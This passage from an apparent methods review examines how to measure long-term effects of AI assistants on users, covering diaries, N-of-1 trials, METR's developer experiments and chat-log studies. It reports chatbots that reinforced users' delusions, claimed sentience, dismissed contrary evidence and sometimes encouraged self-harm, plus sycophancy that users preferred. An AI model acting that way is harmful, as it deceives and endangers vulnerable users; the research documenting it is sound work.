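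A short diary provides very little information about any one participant. An employee who answers on 8 of 10 days has eight pairs of values for AI use and the outcome. If the two were unrelated, chance alone would give that person's correlation a standard deviation of about 0.38. Even with 100 days of answers, it would be about 0.10. Panels provide even less information, since workers in Makridis's data answered 2.41 surveys on average. With two surveys, a person has one change in AI use and one in the outcome, which can look related even if they aren't.

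### The time between measurements

Usami notes that the size of a cross-lagged coefficient depends on the time between waves. Imagine a process that works in the same way every day. An extra unit of AI use lowers the next day's unaided score by 0.05 units. Habits persist, so 90% of any departure in AI use remains the next day, and 90% of any departure in the score remains as well. After *k* days, the effect of the original extra unit on the score is

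−0.05 × k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹

| Days between measurements | Coefficient a study would find |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 |
| 7 | −0.19 |
| 10 | −0.19 |
| 30 | −0.07 |
| 120 | Practically zero |

The effect of extra AI use on the score grows at first because the extra use continues for a while and keeps lowering the score. It later fades as AI use and the score return to their usual levels. A daily diary would correctly find a small effect after a day, a weekly survey one nearly four times as large after a week, and a panel with waves four months apart no effect after four months.

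Folk and Dunn's survey could therefore have missed effects on loneliness that last a few days or weeks. The interval in the Gallup data also changed during the study, from once a year until 2025 to every quarter after that. Researchers can handle unequal gaps with *continuous-time models*, which estimate a process that unfolds at every moment. Many researchers pay little attention to time, however. Sonnentag and colleagues cite a review of 91 articles based on diaries and similar designs, only 15 of which modelled time as a variable of interest.

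Researchers can study both daily and long-term change by combining diaries with a panel in a *measurement burst design*. Every autumn and spring, Lena might keep a two-week diary that includes short unaided tests. Each diary would show how her scores vary with her daily use, and comparing the diaries would show whether her average score or that relationship had changed.

### Deadlines, missed prompts and the effect of asking

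Comparing people with themselves does not remove the influence of circumstances that change, such as Lena's hard and easy weeks. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that the random-intercept model cannot account for such circumstances, so it too can produce false findings. Folk and Dunn addressed some of the obvious possibilities by asking about major life events, such as break-ups and moving house, but they could not ask about everything that might make a person both lonelier and more interested in chatbots.

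Many diary studies control for the outcome's earlier value, such as that morning's mood. Sonnentag and colleagues explain that this links the predictor to a change in the outcome but does not establish causation. A deadline that appears at noon can still affect both AI use and mood in the afternoon. Researchers can get stronger evidence by randomly choosing the days on which people receive a treatment.

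Diaries also have gaps. Two reviews, each covering nearly 500 studies, found that participants answered an average of 77% and 79% of prompts. The true figures may be lower, because 30% to 50% of studies don't report response rates. Missing answers distort the results most when people skip the occasions that matter. Suppose Lena uses her assistant for an hour and scores 60 on eight ordinary days, then uses it for four hours and scores 50 on two days before a deadline. If she is too busy to answer on those two days, her diary will show constant use and constant scores. Statistical methods can fill in missing answers, but they work best when the recorded data explain why the answers are missing.

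Even the answers people give may be careless. In one study that Sonnentag and colleagues cite, 26% of responses were either careless to some degree or unusually slow.

Regular questions can also change the people who answer them. Over the course of a diary study, participants tend to respond faster and their answers vary less. Sonnentag and colleagues describe an earlier study that asked employees about their planning on some mornings but not others. The comparison gave some evidence that the questions affected what people did later in the day. A student who must report every evening how much she relied on AI might likewise begin to rely on it less. Leaving out the question on random days would help measure this effect, but it would also leave more gaps in the diary.

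### Whether diaries can guide AI development

Denton and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google, doubt that existing diary and panel methods can keep up with AI development. They argue that these methods are hard to scale and that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours, because many other things affect people's lives. The evidence also generally arrives after a model is developed and rarely affects how developers train or test it.

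Delay is the most serious of these problems. Participants in a 12-month panel may use several models before it ends, so the results may describe an assistant that no longer exists. Scale is sometimes less of an obstacle, because a few hundred people can be enough to estimate an average within-person association, though not to detect rare harms.

Denton and colleagues want researchers to find ways to turn long-term evidence into training objectives and tests for new models. For example, a diary study might find that people's unaided scores fall after weeks in which the assistant mostly gave them finished answers. If an experiment confirmed that the finished answers caused the decline, a developer could test how readily each new model gives them, without waiting a year for another panel. But the test would be based on harm to the average participant, and some users might learn more from a finished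 answer than from a hint.

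## N-of-1 trials of AI assistance

A diary might show that Lena scores lower on days when she uses her assistant more, but a deadline could explain both. She can rule out that explanation by randomizing when she uses the assistant. In an *N-of-1 trial*, one person goes through many periods with and without a treatment, in random order, and compares the two sets. This works well for effects that appear and fade quickly. Lena is worried about a slow loss of skill, which a simple version of the trial would almost entirely miss.

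The N-of-1 design comes from medicine, where Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University promoted it in the 1980s as a way to choose treatments for individual patients. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with chronic pain who alternates weekly between two drugs and rates the pain every day. According to *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026), doctors commonly use these trials for chronic conditions in which patients respond so differently that an average effect is of little use.

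An N-of-1 trial estimates an effect on one person, averaged over many occasions. Daza calls this the average period treatment effect. The calculation uses only Lena's data, so it doesn't require assuming that she resembles other students.

### From question to decision

Lena first needs a question that a trial of a few weeks can answer, such as "On days when I work with the assistant, do I do worse on problems I solve alone that evening?" The question "Is the assistant weakening my reasoning?" is too broad.

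For a baseline, she takes the evening test every day for two weeks while working as usual. By the end, the largest practice gains should be over, and she will know how much her scores vary from day to day, which determines how long the trial has to be.

She then shuffles 40 cards, 20 of them marked "AI", and draws one each morning. Strict alternation would be simpler, but it could coincide with a pattern in her timetable. She would also know in advance which days allow AI and could save her hardest work for them. Drawing the card in the morning makes this harder.

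Many trials include a *washout*, a gap that lets the effect of one period fade before the next begins. Daza describes a study in which two researchers tested how lack of sleep affected their own blood glucose. In a sleep-deprived period, they slept no more than four hours on the first night, then at least six hours on each of the next two to recover. Lena might treat the night between two days as her washout if she believes the assistant's effect on her evening score is gone by morning.

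The participant's expectations should have little influence on the outcome measure. She can take parallel forms of a test in random order, and a computer can score them. But she always knows whether she has used the assistant, because it has no convincing placebo, and she may try harder on days when a high score would support what she hopes to show.

She should also fix the analysis in advance. In the sleep study, only one of the two researchers provided enough data to analyse. In the planned model, glucose was about 1% higher after a short night (p = 0.023). When the researchers adjusted the model afterwards, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.66). Someone who chose between such models after seeing the results could report either answer.

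Lena's simplest analysis is to subtract her average on days without AI from her average on AI days. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, a computer can reshuffle the 40 labels thousands of times and count how often a difference at least as large appears. If she uses the assistant on a day assigned to no AI, she should still count it as a day without AI. She is most likely to do this on her hardest days, and moving those days to the AI group would bring back the bias that the cards removed.

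Finally, she decides before the trial what result would change her behaviour. She might decide to stop using the assistant on the day before an exam if using it then seems to lower her score by 5 points or more. To rely on the result next term, she must also assume that the effect will stay about the same and that she behaved in the trial roughly as she normally would.

### What 40 days can detect

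If Lena's daily scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the scores on different days are independent, the calculation is:

standard error of the difference = 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 3.2 points

smallest effect detected with 80% power = 2.8 × 3.16 = 8.9 points

To detect an effect of *d* points, she needs 2 × (2.8 × 10 / *d*)² days in each condition. The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

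| True effect | Days per condition | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 points | 20 | 40 |
| 5 points | 63 | 126 |
| 3 points | 174 | 348 |
| 2 points | 392 | 784 |

Detecting an effect of 3 points would therefore take nearly a year of daily tests. A 40-day trial would detect it only about 16% of the time. When it did, the estimate would be more than twice the true effect, because a difference must reach 6.2 points to be statistically significant.

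Taking several tests each evening helps only somewhat, because it reduces measurement error but not real differences between days, such as how well she slept. If each accounts for half the variance in her daily scores, four tests an evening reduce the standard deviation from 10 to 7.9, and the smallest detectable effect is then 7.0 points.

### A loss that both kinds of day share

The calculation assumed that an AI day affects only that day's score. If each AI day instead permanently lowers Lena's unaided ability by 0.2 points, she loses 4 points over the 20 AI days. But the accumulated loss lowers her score on every later test, whether or not she used AI that day.

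By the evening of an AI day, she has had an average of 10.5 AI days, including that one. By the evening of a day without AI, she has had an average of 10. Her expected losses are therefore 2.1 and 2.0 points, so she would measure a difference of about 0.1 points. With a standard error of 3.2, she would conclude that the assistant has no noticeable effect. If she took the test in the morning, before using the assistant, her scores would look 0.1 points better on AI days, because she would have had an average of only 9.5 earlier AI days.

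Running the trial for longer does not help. Over 80 days, she would lose 8 points, but the expected difference between the two kinds of day would still be 0.1.

This is an extreme case of carryover. *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR)* (Daza and Schneider, 2023) describes carryover as interference between a person's earlier and later periods, similar to the interference between people when one patient's vaccination protects another. Each day has two possible outcomes if Lena's score depends only on that day's card, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if it depends on the last ten cards. In the ten-card case, "the effect of the assistant" could refer to many comparisons between those outcomes.

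A washout works only if the treatment's effect goes away, and Daza points out that in education it often does not. Researchers in psychology and education therefore often switch the treatment only once, after a baseline phase, and take many measurements in each phase. A student who loses a skill might recover it with practice, but nobody knows how many days without AI Lena would need.

The daily trial could still show whether an afternoon with the assistant leaves her tired or distracted in the evening, or whether she finishes her homework sooner.

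### Long blocks and staggered starts

Longer periods make a slow decline easier to detect. Lena could spend one block of days without the assistant and another with it, then fit a straight line to her scores in each block. If using the assistant lowers her scores by 0.2 points a day, the slopes of the two lines should differ by 0.2 points a day.

With 20 days in each block, the standard error of the difference in slope is 0.55 points a day, so she would almost certainly miss the loss. With 80 days in each, it is 0.07, and she would have about an 83% chance of detecting the loss. Making the blocks four times as long makes the comparison eight times as precise, because there are four times as many scores and they are spread over four times as many days. But she would have lost 16 points by the end, so a trial on one person may have to cause a good deal of this kind of harm to establish it.

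With a single switch, anything else that changes at about the same time, such as a new teacher, could also explain a change in slope. Using more blocks reduces this risk, but randomizing blocks allows fewer possible orders than randomizing single days. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 AI days out of 40, but only six ways to order four ten-day blocks, two of them with AI. With six orders, even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 2/6, or 0.33. Eight blocks allow 70 orders, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.03.

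Several people can also start using the assistant at different times, which psychologists call a *multiple-baseline design*. Four students might start after 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks, in random order. An exam period would affect them all in the same week, whereas harm from the assistant should begin in each student only after that student starts using it. The students can start in 24 possible orders, so the probability that their scores would begin to fall in exactly the order they started by luck is 1 in 24, or about 4%.

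Unaided tests before and after the trial can reveal the accumulated loss that daily comparisons miss. Lena would need about 20 sittings before and 20 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point fall, because scores on the test from the earlier example have a standard error of 4.5 points. These tests would not show what caused the fall, so they work best with staggered starts.

### Modelling delayed effects

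Researchers can also include delayed effects in the analysis. Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, use an *impulse-response model*, in which a score depends on the treatments of the last *K* days:

score on day t = α + β₁Zₜ + β₂Zₜ₋₁ + … + β_K Zₜ₋K₊₁ + error

*Z* is 1 on an AI day and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the effect of using AI today, β₂ the effect of having used it yesterday, and so on. If an AI day lowers Lena's score by 2 points that evening and by 1 point on each of the next two evenings, the coefficients are −2, −1 and −1. If a coin flip decided each day whether she used AI, comparing AI days with other days would give only the −2. If she used AI every day, the three effects would add up to a 4-point drop, which is the cumulative effect.

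The cumulative effect of AI assistance is much harder to estimate than its effect on a single day. If a coin flip decides each day whether the user gets assistance, the coefficient for each day's effect has a standard error of about 3.2 points in a 40-day trial. The cumulative effect is the sum of these coefficients, so their errors add up. For effects lasting ten days, the standard error of the sum is at least 3.2 × √10, or about 10 points.

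Guo and Liang worked out which schedules give the most precise estimates. Flipping a fair coin each day is best for estimating the effect at a single delay, and it is also a safe choice for someone interested in several effects. For the cumulative effect, they recommend switching in regular blocks of about K − 1 + √(K − 1) days, where K is the number of days effects last. If effects last ten days, each block would be about 12 days. A block has to be long enough for the full effect to build up, but longer blocks leave fewer switches to learn from.

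Guo and Liang assume that effects end after *K* days, so their results do not cover a permanent loss. They also assume that the researcher has already removed any predictable trend from the scores, perhaps using records from before the experiment. If Lena estimated the trend from the trial itself and subtracted it, she could remove the 4-point decline she was looking for.

### When the assistant changes

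A company may update an assistant in the middle of a trial. If the old version lowers Lena's evening score by 6 points and a new one, released halfway through, raises it by 2, her 40-day trial will show an average loss of about 2 points, which is not the effect of either version. Choosing at random which days she uses AI at least lets her compare both versions with days without it. If she used two long blocks instead, an update might arrive close to the switch between them, and she could not tell the effects of the two changes apart.

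Lena can record the version each day or, where the company allows it, keep using an old one. Staggered starts also help, since an update reaches all the students on the same date. Memory is harder to handle, because an assistant that stores information about its user may behave differently on the twentieth AI day than on the first. This is carryover in the assistant, and it would occur even if Lena had not changed.

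### METR's trials of software developers

The best-known experiment to randomise AI use within individuals measured programming speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report this trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

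Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, according to the developers' predictions, and the analysis adjusted for this. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. This is a good reason to measure the effect in a trial rather than rely on participants' impressions.

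The developers mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result does not describe the much stronger coding agents of late 2026. It also reflects the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs from the effect of using it. The developers did not use AI in 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and they used it in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed.

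Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each developer, and 75% of them were slower with AI. These estimates are too noisy to show that AI sped up the other quarter, because each developer completed only about 15 tasks on average. If tasks vary as much for one developer as in the whole sample, an individual estimate of 19% more time has a 95% interval from about 36% less time to about 120% more. Even if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, only about 71% of them would appear slower because of this noise, so the observed 75% is not evidence that the developers responded differently.

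Conclusions about individuals can be fragile. At first, only one participant appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and this developer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper was online, a second developer reported that they had made a mistake and had more than 100 hours of experience. AI had slowed this developer down, and the estimated speedup for the two combined fell to roughly zero.

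The paper also raises a problem that matters for Lena. AI can seem to save more time because a person has become worse at working without it. A developer who needs two hours for a task with or without AI saves no time by using it. If the same developer later needs two and a half hours without AI and still two hours with it, AI appears to save 20% of the time, even though the only change is that the developer has lost skill.

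In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

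Such choices can hide most of an effect. If AI saves 5% of the time on six of a developer's tasks and 60% on four others, all of equal length, the average saving is 27%. If the developer withholds those four, the trial will show a saving of only 5%. Lena's trial would have the same flaw if she suspended it before every deadline. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. People who ran several AI agents at once found it difficult to report how long a task had taken.

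METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, which people might follow more closely. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would prevent developers from picking tasks, but it would turn the study into a group trial and might deter even more of them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR suspects the answers are too high, partly because developers' beliefs differed from the measured results in its first trial.

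### One developer and a coin

The programmer Mike Judge ran a similar experiment alone. In his description, quoted in Kling's *AI and Software Productivity*, he estimated how long a task would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, then recorded the start and end times. After six weeks, the results were not statistically significant, and Judge calculated that it would take another four months to find out whether AI helped or hindered him.

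jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) quotes another part of the account, in which AI appeared to slow Judge down by a median of 21%. Judge noted that this matched METR's 19% but also that it could be chance. The match adds little, since an experiment this small could easily have produced a very different figure. It was still informative about large effects, and Judge felt able to rule out a doubling of speed.

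People who are unwilling to follow a random schedule can try to simulate a randomised trial. Daza and Schneider fitted a model to 222 days of sleep and step counts from Daza's fitness tracker, then randomised the days inside the model. The method depends on a record of everything that influences both variables. If Lena's diary leaves out deadlines, the simulated trial's estimate of the assistant's effect will include the effect of deadlines. If she uses the assistant before every deadline, the diary will have no pre-deadline days without it for comparison.

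### A coaching chatbot in three versions

A trial that randomises or rotates versions of an assistant doesn't require anyone to give it up. For *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built non-empathetic, standard and empathetic versions of a chatbot that encourages people to exercise. Participants spoke to it every two days for six weeks and got a different version each week. Of the 33 people who started, 13 provided enough data for the main analysis.

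Average daily steps were 4,741 with the non-empathetic version, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the empathetic one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because the effect of one version may carry over into the next week, Li and colleagues also looked at the change in steps between the first and last day of each week. The average changes were −96, +82 and +99 steps, again without significant differences.

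Looking at changes within a week does not solve the problem, because the non-empathetic version always came after the empathetic one. Participants began at different points but all followed the same cycle. If the empathetic version raised someone's daily steps by 500 and this gain faded over the following week, their steps would fall by 500 during the non-empathetic version even if that version had no effect. Giving half the participants the reverse cycle would have helped separate each version's effect from the after-effect of the previous one.

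Participants' daily steps rose by about 69 with each day in the study, regardless of which version of the chatbot they had. Over six weeks, that is an increase of about 2,900 steps a day, far more than any difference between the versions. Participants said that having to report to the chatbot kept them active, but the study had no period without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the increase the chatbot caused.

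None of these experiments measured reasoning, and no published N-of-1 trial appears to have tested how an AI assistant affects one person's unaided reasoning. Group experiments do include suitable tests. In an experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), for example, people practised fractions with an assistant and then took a test without it, but each person went through only one of the five conditions.

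### Micro-randomised trials

An assistant can also randomise its own behaviour many times a day. In a *micro-randomised trial*, researchers randomise at many moments whether a person receives a particular intervention, and measure what happens shortly afterwards. Daza explains that such a trial is usually designed to estimate an average effect across all participants at a given decision point, whereas an N-of-1 trial is designed to estimate the effect on one particular person.

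A homework assistant could use this design to compare hints with finished answers. Each time a student asks for help, the assistant would randomly give one or the other, then set a similar problem for the student to solve alone. Five requests a day for 40 days would give 200 results per student. If students solve about 60% of the follow-up problems, the standard error of the difference between hints and answers is about 7 percentage points for one student and about 0.7 for 100 students who respond alike.

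Randomly assigning a hint or a finished answer to each problem would give a precise estimate of the effect on the next problem, but not of the effect of a year of finished answers, because every student would get both and carry the combined effect forward. To study the longer-term effect, researchers would have to randomise longer periods or whole students.

Konigorski and colleagues propose using N-of-1 trials to personalise AI models. For each user, a system would switch between variants across sessions or days and compare the results. The variants might differ in whether they have memory, or in whether their style is formal or casual. The system would start from what works for most people and rely more on the user's own results as they accumulate.

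The outcomes they suggest are satisfaction, task success and engagement. All of these can improve while a user's unaided reasoning gets worse. Users may also prefer the version that is worse for them, as with the sycophantic model in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. A system that personalised itself by satisfaction alone could learn to give each user the version that harms them most. Occasional unaided tests would reduce this risk, but they would have to measure lasting effects, which rapid switching conceals.

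### Combining many people's trials

A single 40-day trial is imprecise, but results from other people can improve it through partial pooling. Suppose Lena's trial suggests that AI use costs her 8 points on the evening test, with a standard error of 3.2. Similar trials with many other students show an average loss of 2 points, and their true individual effects have a standard deviation of 3. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

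weight on Lena's own result = 3² / (3² + 3.2²) = 0.47

pooled estimate = 2 + 0.47 × (8 − 2) = 4.8 points

Lena's result moves more than halfway towards the average because bad luck probably explains part of it. Few students truly lose 8 points, but a student who truly loses 4 or 5 can easily show a loss of 8 by chance. The 95% interval also narrows, from about 2–14 points to about 0.5–9.

Pooling can also make a result informative when it is too weak to be significant alone. If her trial had shown a loss of 4 points, the usual interval would have included zero. After pooling, the estimated loss would be 2.9 points, with a probability of about 91% that the assistant causes her at least some loss.

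The individual trials also improve estimates for the whole population. With 100 trials, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.44 points. Researchers can estimate the spread of true effects by subtracting the variance due to chance, about 10, from the variance of the 100 results, about 19. This leaves a variance of about 9, which corresponds to the standard deviation of 3. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the students score higher on AI days.

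Partial pooling assumes that Lena is, as far as anyone knows, a typical draw from the same population, and that the trials used comparable assistants and tests. Researchers also need enough trials to estimate the average and the spread well. The calculation above also assumes a bell curve, which could be badly wrong. If 90% of students lose 1 point and the other 10% lose 11, the average is still 2 and the standard deviation is still 3. Given Lena's result of 8, there is about a 45% chance that she belongs to the group that loses 11 points. The estimate of 4.8 would describe neither group, and it could reassure someone who is being seriously harmed.

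In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) applied partial pooling to METR's second trial. The average developer was 7% faster with AI, and the highest individual estimate was 25%. TFD gives no measure of uncertainty for either figure, so it is hard to say how much the developers differed. Pooling also cannot supply data on the tasks that developers withheld.

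Combining the trials cannot correct a bias they all share. If 100 students each permanently lose 0.2 points of ability on every AI day, each will have lost 4 points by the end of a 40-day trial with random daily assignment. The combined result would be an average loss of about 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3.

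## Conversation records and case histories

An N-of-1 trial needs someone willing to use an assistant on a schedule, whereas chat histories build up through ordinary use. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have a dated record of nearly all their exchanges with it, which researchers can read in order.

Timing can change what the same messages mean. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who mentions mental health problems ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may only reflect curiosity about the topic, while one mention in each of ten weekly sessions may be a sign of a more serious problem. A developer who rates every session separately could flag the curious user and miss the one with the more serious problem.

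Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to collect conversations over long periods, measure how users' behaviour changes, and use the results to train models. They warn that psychological ratings based only on what people write are weak approximations, and that a user who never mentions a problem may still have it. People also choose when to write, so someone who starts opening the assistant only on bad days will appear in the record to be getting worse, even if bad days are no more frequent than before.

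### Six thousand heavy users

OpenAI has tracked individual accounts in this way. As part of the project that included the four-week trial with MIT, researchers followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, for about three months (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any day joined the group and stayed in it. The analysis covered the approximately 6,000 users in the group who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

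A language model checked each voice conversation for 25 signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, requests for support, or the assistant calling the user by a pet name. Most of these signs were rare or absent in most users' conversations, but a small number of users had some of them in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues measured change in users with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the group. For each user and each sign, they calculated the daily share of conversations with that sign and fitted a straight line through the shares. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, while a minority of users showed a rise. In the paper's summary, they report little change in most users and meaningful changes, in both directions, in a small subset, but they give no counts.

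Some of these slopes are probably due to chance. If a user has two conversations a day for 14 days, and each has a constant 20% chance of containing a certain sign, the fitted rise or fall over the two weeks would have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Even with 80 days of data, it would be about 11 points. So even in a group of users whose habits never changed, some would have rising lines and others falling ones, while those who never showed the sign would have flat lines.

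The lines could also slope downwards because of how users entered the group. They joined on a day of unusually heavy use, and most people's use probably fell back afterwards. If emotional conversations are more common during heavy use, they would become rarer too.

About 400 users had also answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more of the signs. This supports using the method to compare users, but it does not test how well the method tracks change in a single user. Phang and colleagues say they know too little about the users to tell whether the model or events in their lives caused the increases.

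### Nineteen people with delusions

Reading the conversations can reveal much more about what happened. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a public call, while others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Moore and colleagues kept only logs with evidence of delusional thinking. After reading samples, they defined 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings", and had a Gemini model apply them to every message.

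Several of the histories show how a belief developed. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another relied on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, became convinced that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third challenged the chatbot's claims of sentience with articles and accounts from acquaintances, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

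A single case history can show that a process occurs, the order of its steps, and the exchanges through which it happens. One log of a chatbot encouraging a delusion refutes the claim that its safeguards always prevent this. The order of events can also rule out an explanation, since a chatbot cannot have caused a belief that the user held before their first conversation.

Across the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Romantic talk may prolong conversations, or people having long conversations may be more likely to turn romantic.

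The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Of the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. For the 82 messages with violent thoughts about others, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 17% and 33.3%, so that result is uncertain.

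Percentages of messages are also a poor guide to the typical participant. Two of the 19 people account for 48% of all messages, so Moore and colleagues' finding of delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages mostly reflects the heaviest users. Five participants contributed only a single conversation each, which cannot show any trend across sessions.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but the sample includes only people who came to harm, so it cannot show how risky this behavior is. Suppose that 100 of a million users developed delusions, and that all 100 treated the chatbot as sentient. If 10% of the other users did too, only about 0.1% of the people who treated it as sentient would have developed delusions. To estimate the actual risk, researchers would need logs from similar users who were not harmed. Moore and colleagues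 therefore warn against using their codes to detect delusional conversations.

Collecting more cases of harm would not solve the problem. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases, so the 19 are not isolated. But nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many of these people would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

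Other sources select for good experiences. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Users frequently reported better mental health, and one described progress in giving up alcohol. People who are happy with a companion have more reason to stay in such a community, just as people who feel harmed have more reason to join a support group. Both kinds of account can be true, but comparing the number of stories would not show which outcome is more common.

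### When the classifier is wrong

Hundreds of thousands of messages are too many to label by hand, and automatic labels contain many errors. Moore and colleagues compared the model's labels with the majority view of three human raters. In 280 randomly chosen messages, the model flagged 49 matches, and the raters agreed with only 19. It missed 6 of the 25 matches that the raters found. Two researchers then checked every message the model had flagged in two categories, and rejected 12 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 51 of 133 for violent thoughts.

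Errors at a constant rate make a change look smaller than it is. If a model detects 80% of delusional messages and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a true rise from 5% to 15% of one person's messages will appear as a rise from 13.5% to 20.5%. A change in the error rate is worse because it can create a trend where none exists. Suppose the same person starts writing fantasy stories with the chatbot, and the model now wrongly flags 20% of the non-delusional messages. The measured rate rises from 13.5% to 23%, although the true rate is still 5%. This is a real risk in these logs, since Moore and colleagues needed many revisions to make the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

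### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs of 19 people from the same project to examine whether the chatbots only echoed their users or also influenced them. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect weakens with every turn. The table gives the strength of the effect in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

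| Influence | Initial strength of one message | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users influenced the chatbot strongly but very briefly. The chatbot's influence on users lasted longer, but three turns after a message it was only about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for users' influence on the chatbot. Delusions persisted mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with what it had already written. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model can recover after a harmful answer, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

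The model fitted the data much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. This suggests that chatbots do more than repeat users' beliefs back to them, but it doesn't prove it. A user who already believes in a new theory of physics might first ask cautiously whether it could be true, then state the belief openly after the chatbot says yes. The chatbot's message would help predict the user's next one even if it had no effect on what the user believed. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes of this kind could distort the model's results. An experiment could settle the question, but they consider it unethical to provoke delusions to run one.

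The model also estimates how much the chatbot's initial influence varies between users, with a standard deviation of 0.62 around the average of 1.25. If that influence follows a bell curve, it would fall between roughly 0 and 2.5 for about 95% of similar people. This range is very uncertain because it is based on only 19 people, and it applies only to people who developed delusions and then shared their logs.

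### One person's archive

None of these studies concerns how people approach an ordinary intellectual problem. *Relational Structure in Motion* (Kihara, 2026) comes closer, with a study of Kihara's own conversations with AI from March 2025 to August 2026. The case, which Kihara calls FIREMAY, covers the different "positions" that Kihara came to recognise in the AI's responses and changes in how Kihara worked.

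In May 2025, Kihara typed a half-formed remark, the AI misinterpreted it, and Kihara explained the remark. A year later, Kihara described speaking freely while exploring an idea and wording things carefully only when preparing something for other people. In August 2026, Kihara opened a conversation with an unfinished hypothesis and developed it through the exchange. Kihara concludes that editing and self-censorship now came after exploring an idea instead of before. Kihara does not claim that AI created a new way of thinking, partly because an article from 2018 already shows some of the same habits of self-observation.

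The archive establishes that these exchanges took place on these dates. It is weaker evidence of a trend, because Kihara selected relevant episodes instead of coding the whole archive uniformly. A person who began one in five conversations with a half-formed idea throughout the period would also leave examples from the beginning and the end. A stronger test would draw conversations at random from each month and give them to a coder who did not know the dates.

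Kihara is both participant and researcher, and admits becoming better at noticing such patterns over time. This could make them look more common in later conversations. The paper makes no causal claim. It also includes no test of Kihara's reasoning without AI, so it cannot show whether Kihara reasons better or worse unaided.

Lena's chat logs would have similar strengths and weaknesses. They could show that her requests for complete essays rose from 20% to 60% of her messages over the year, and that the rise began in the week she fell behind in history. But they would not show whether her reasoning had changed.

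### Before and after a first post

Public posts can provide a record from before someone joined a community of chatbot users. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts by users of the companion chatbot Replika from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

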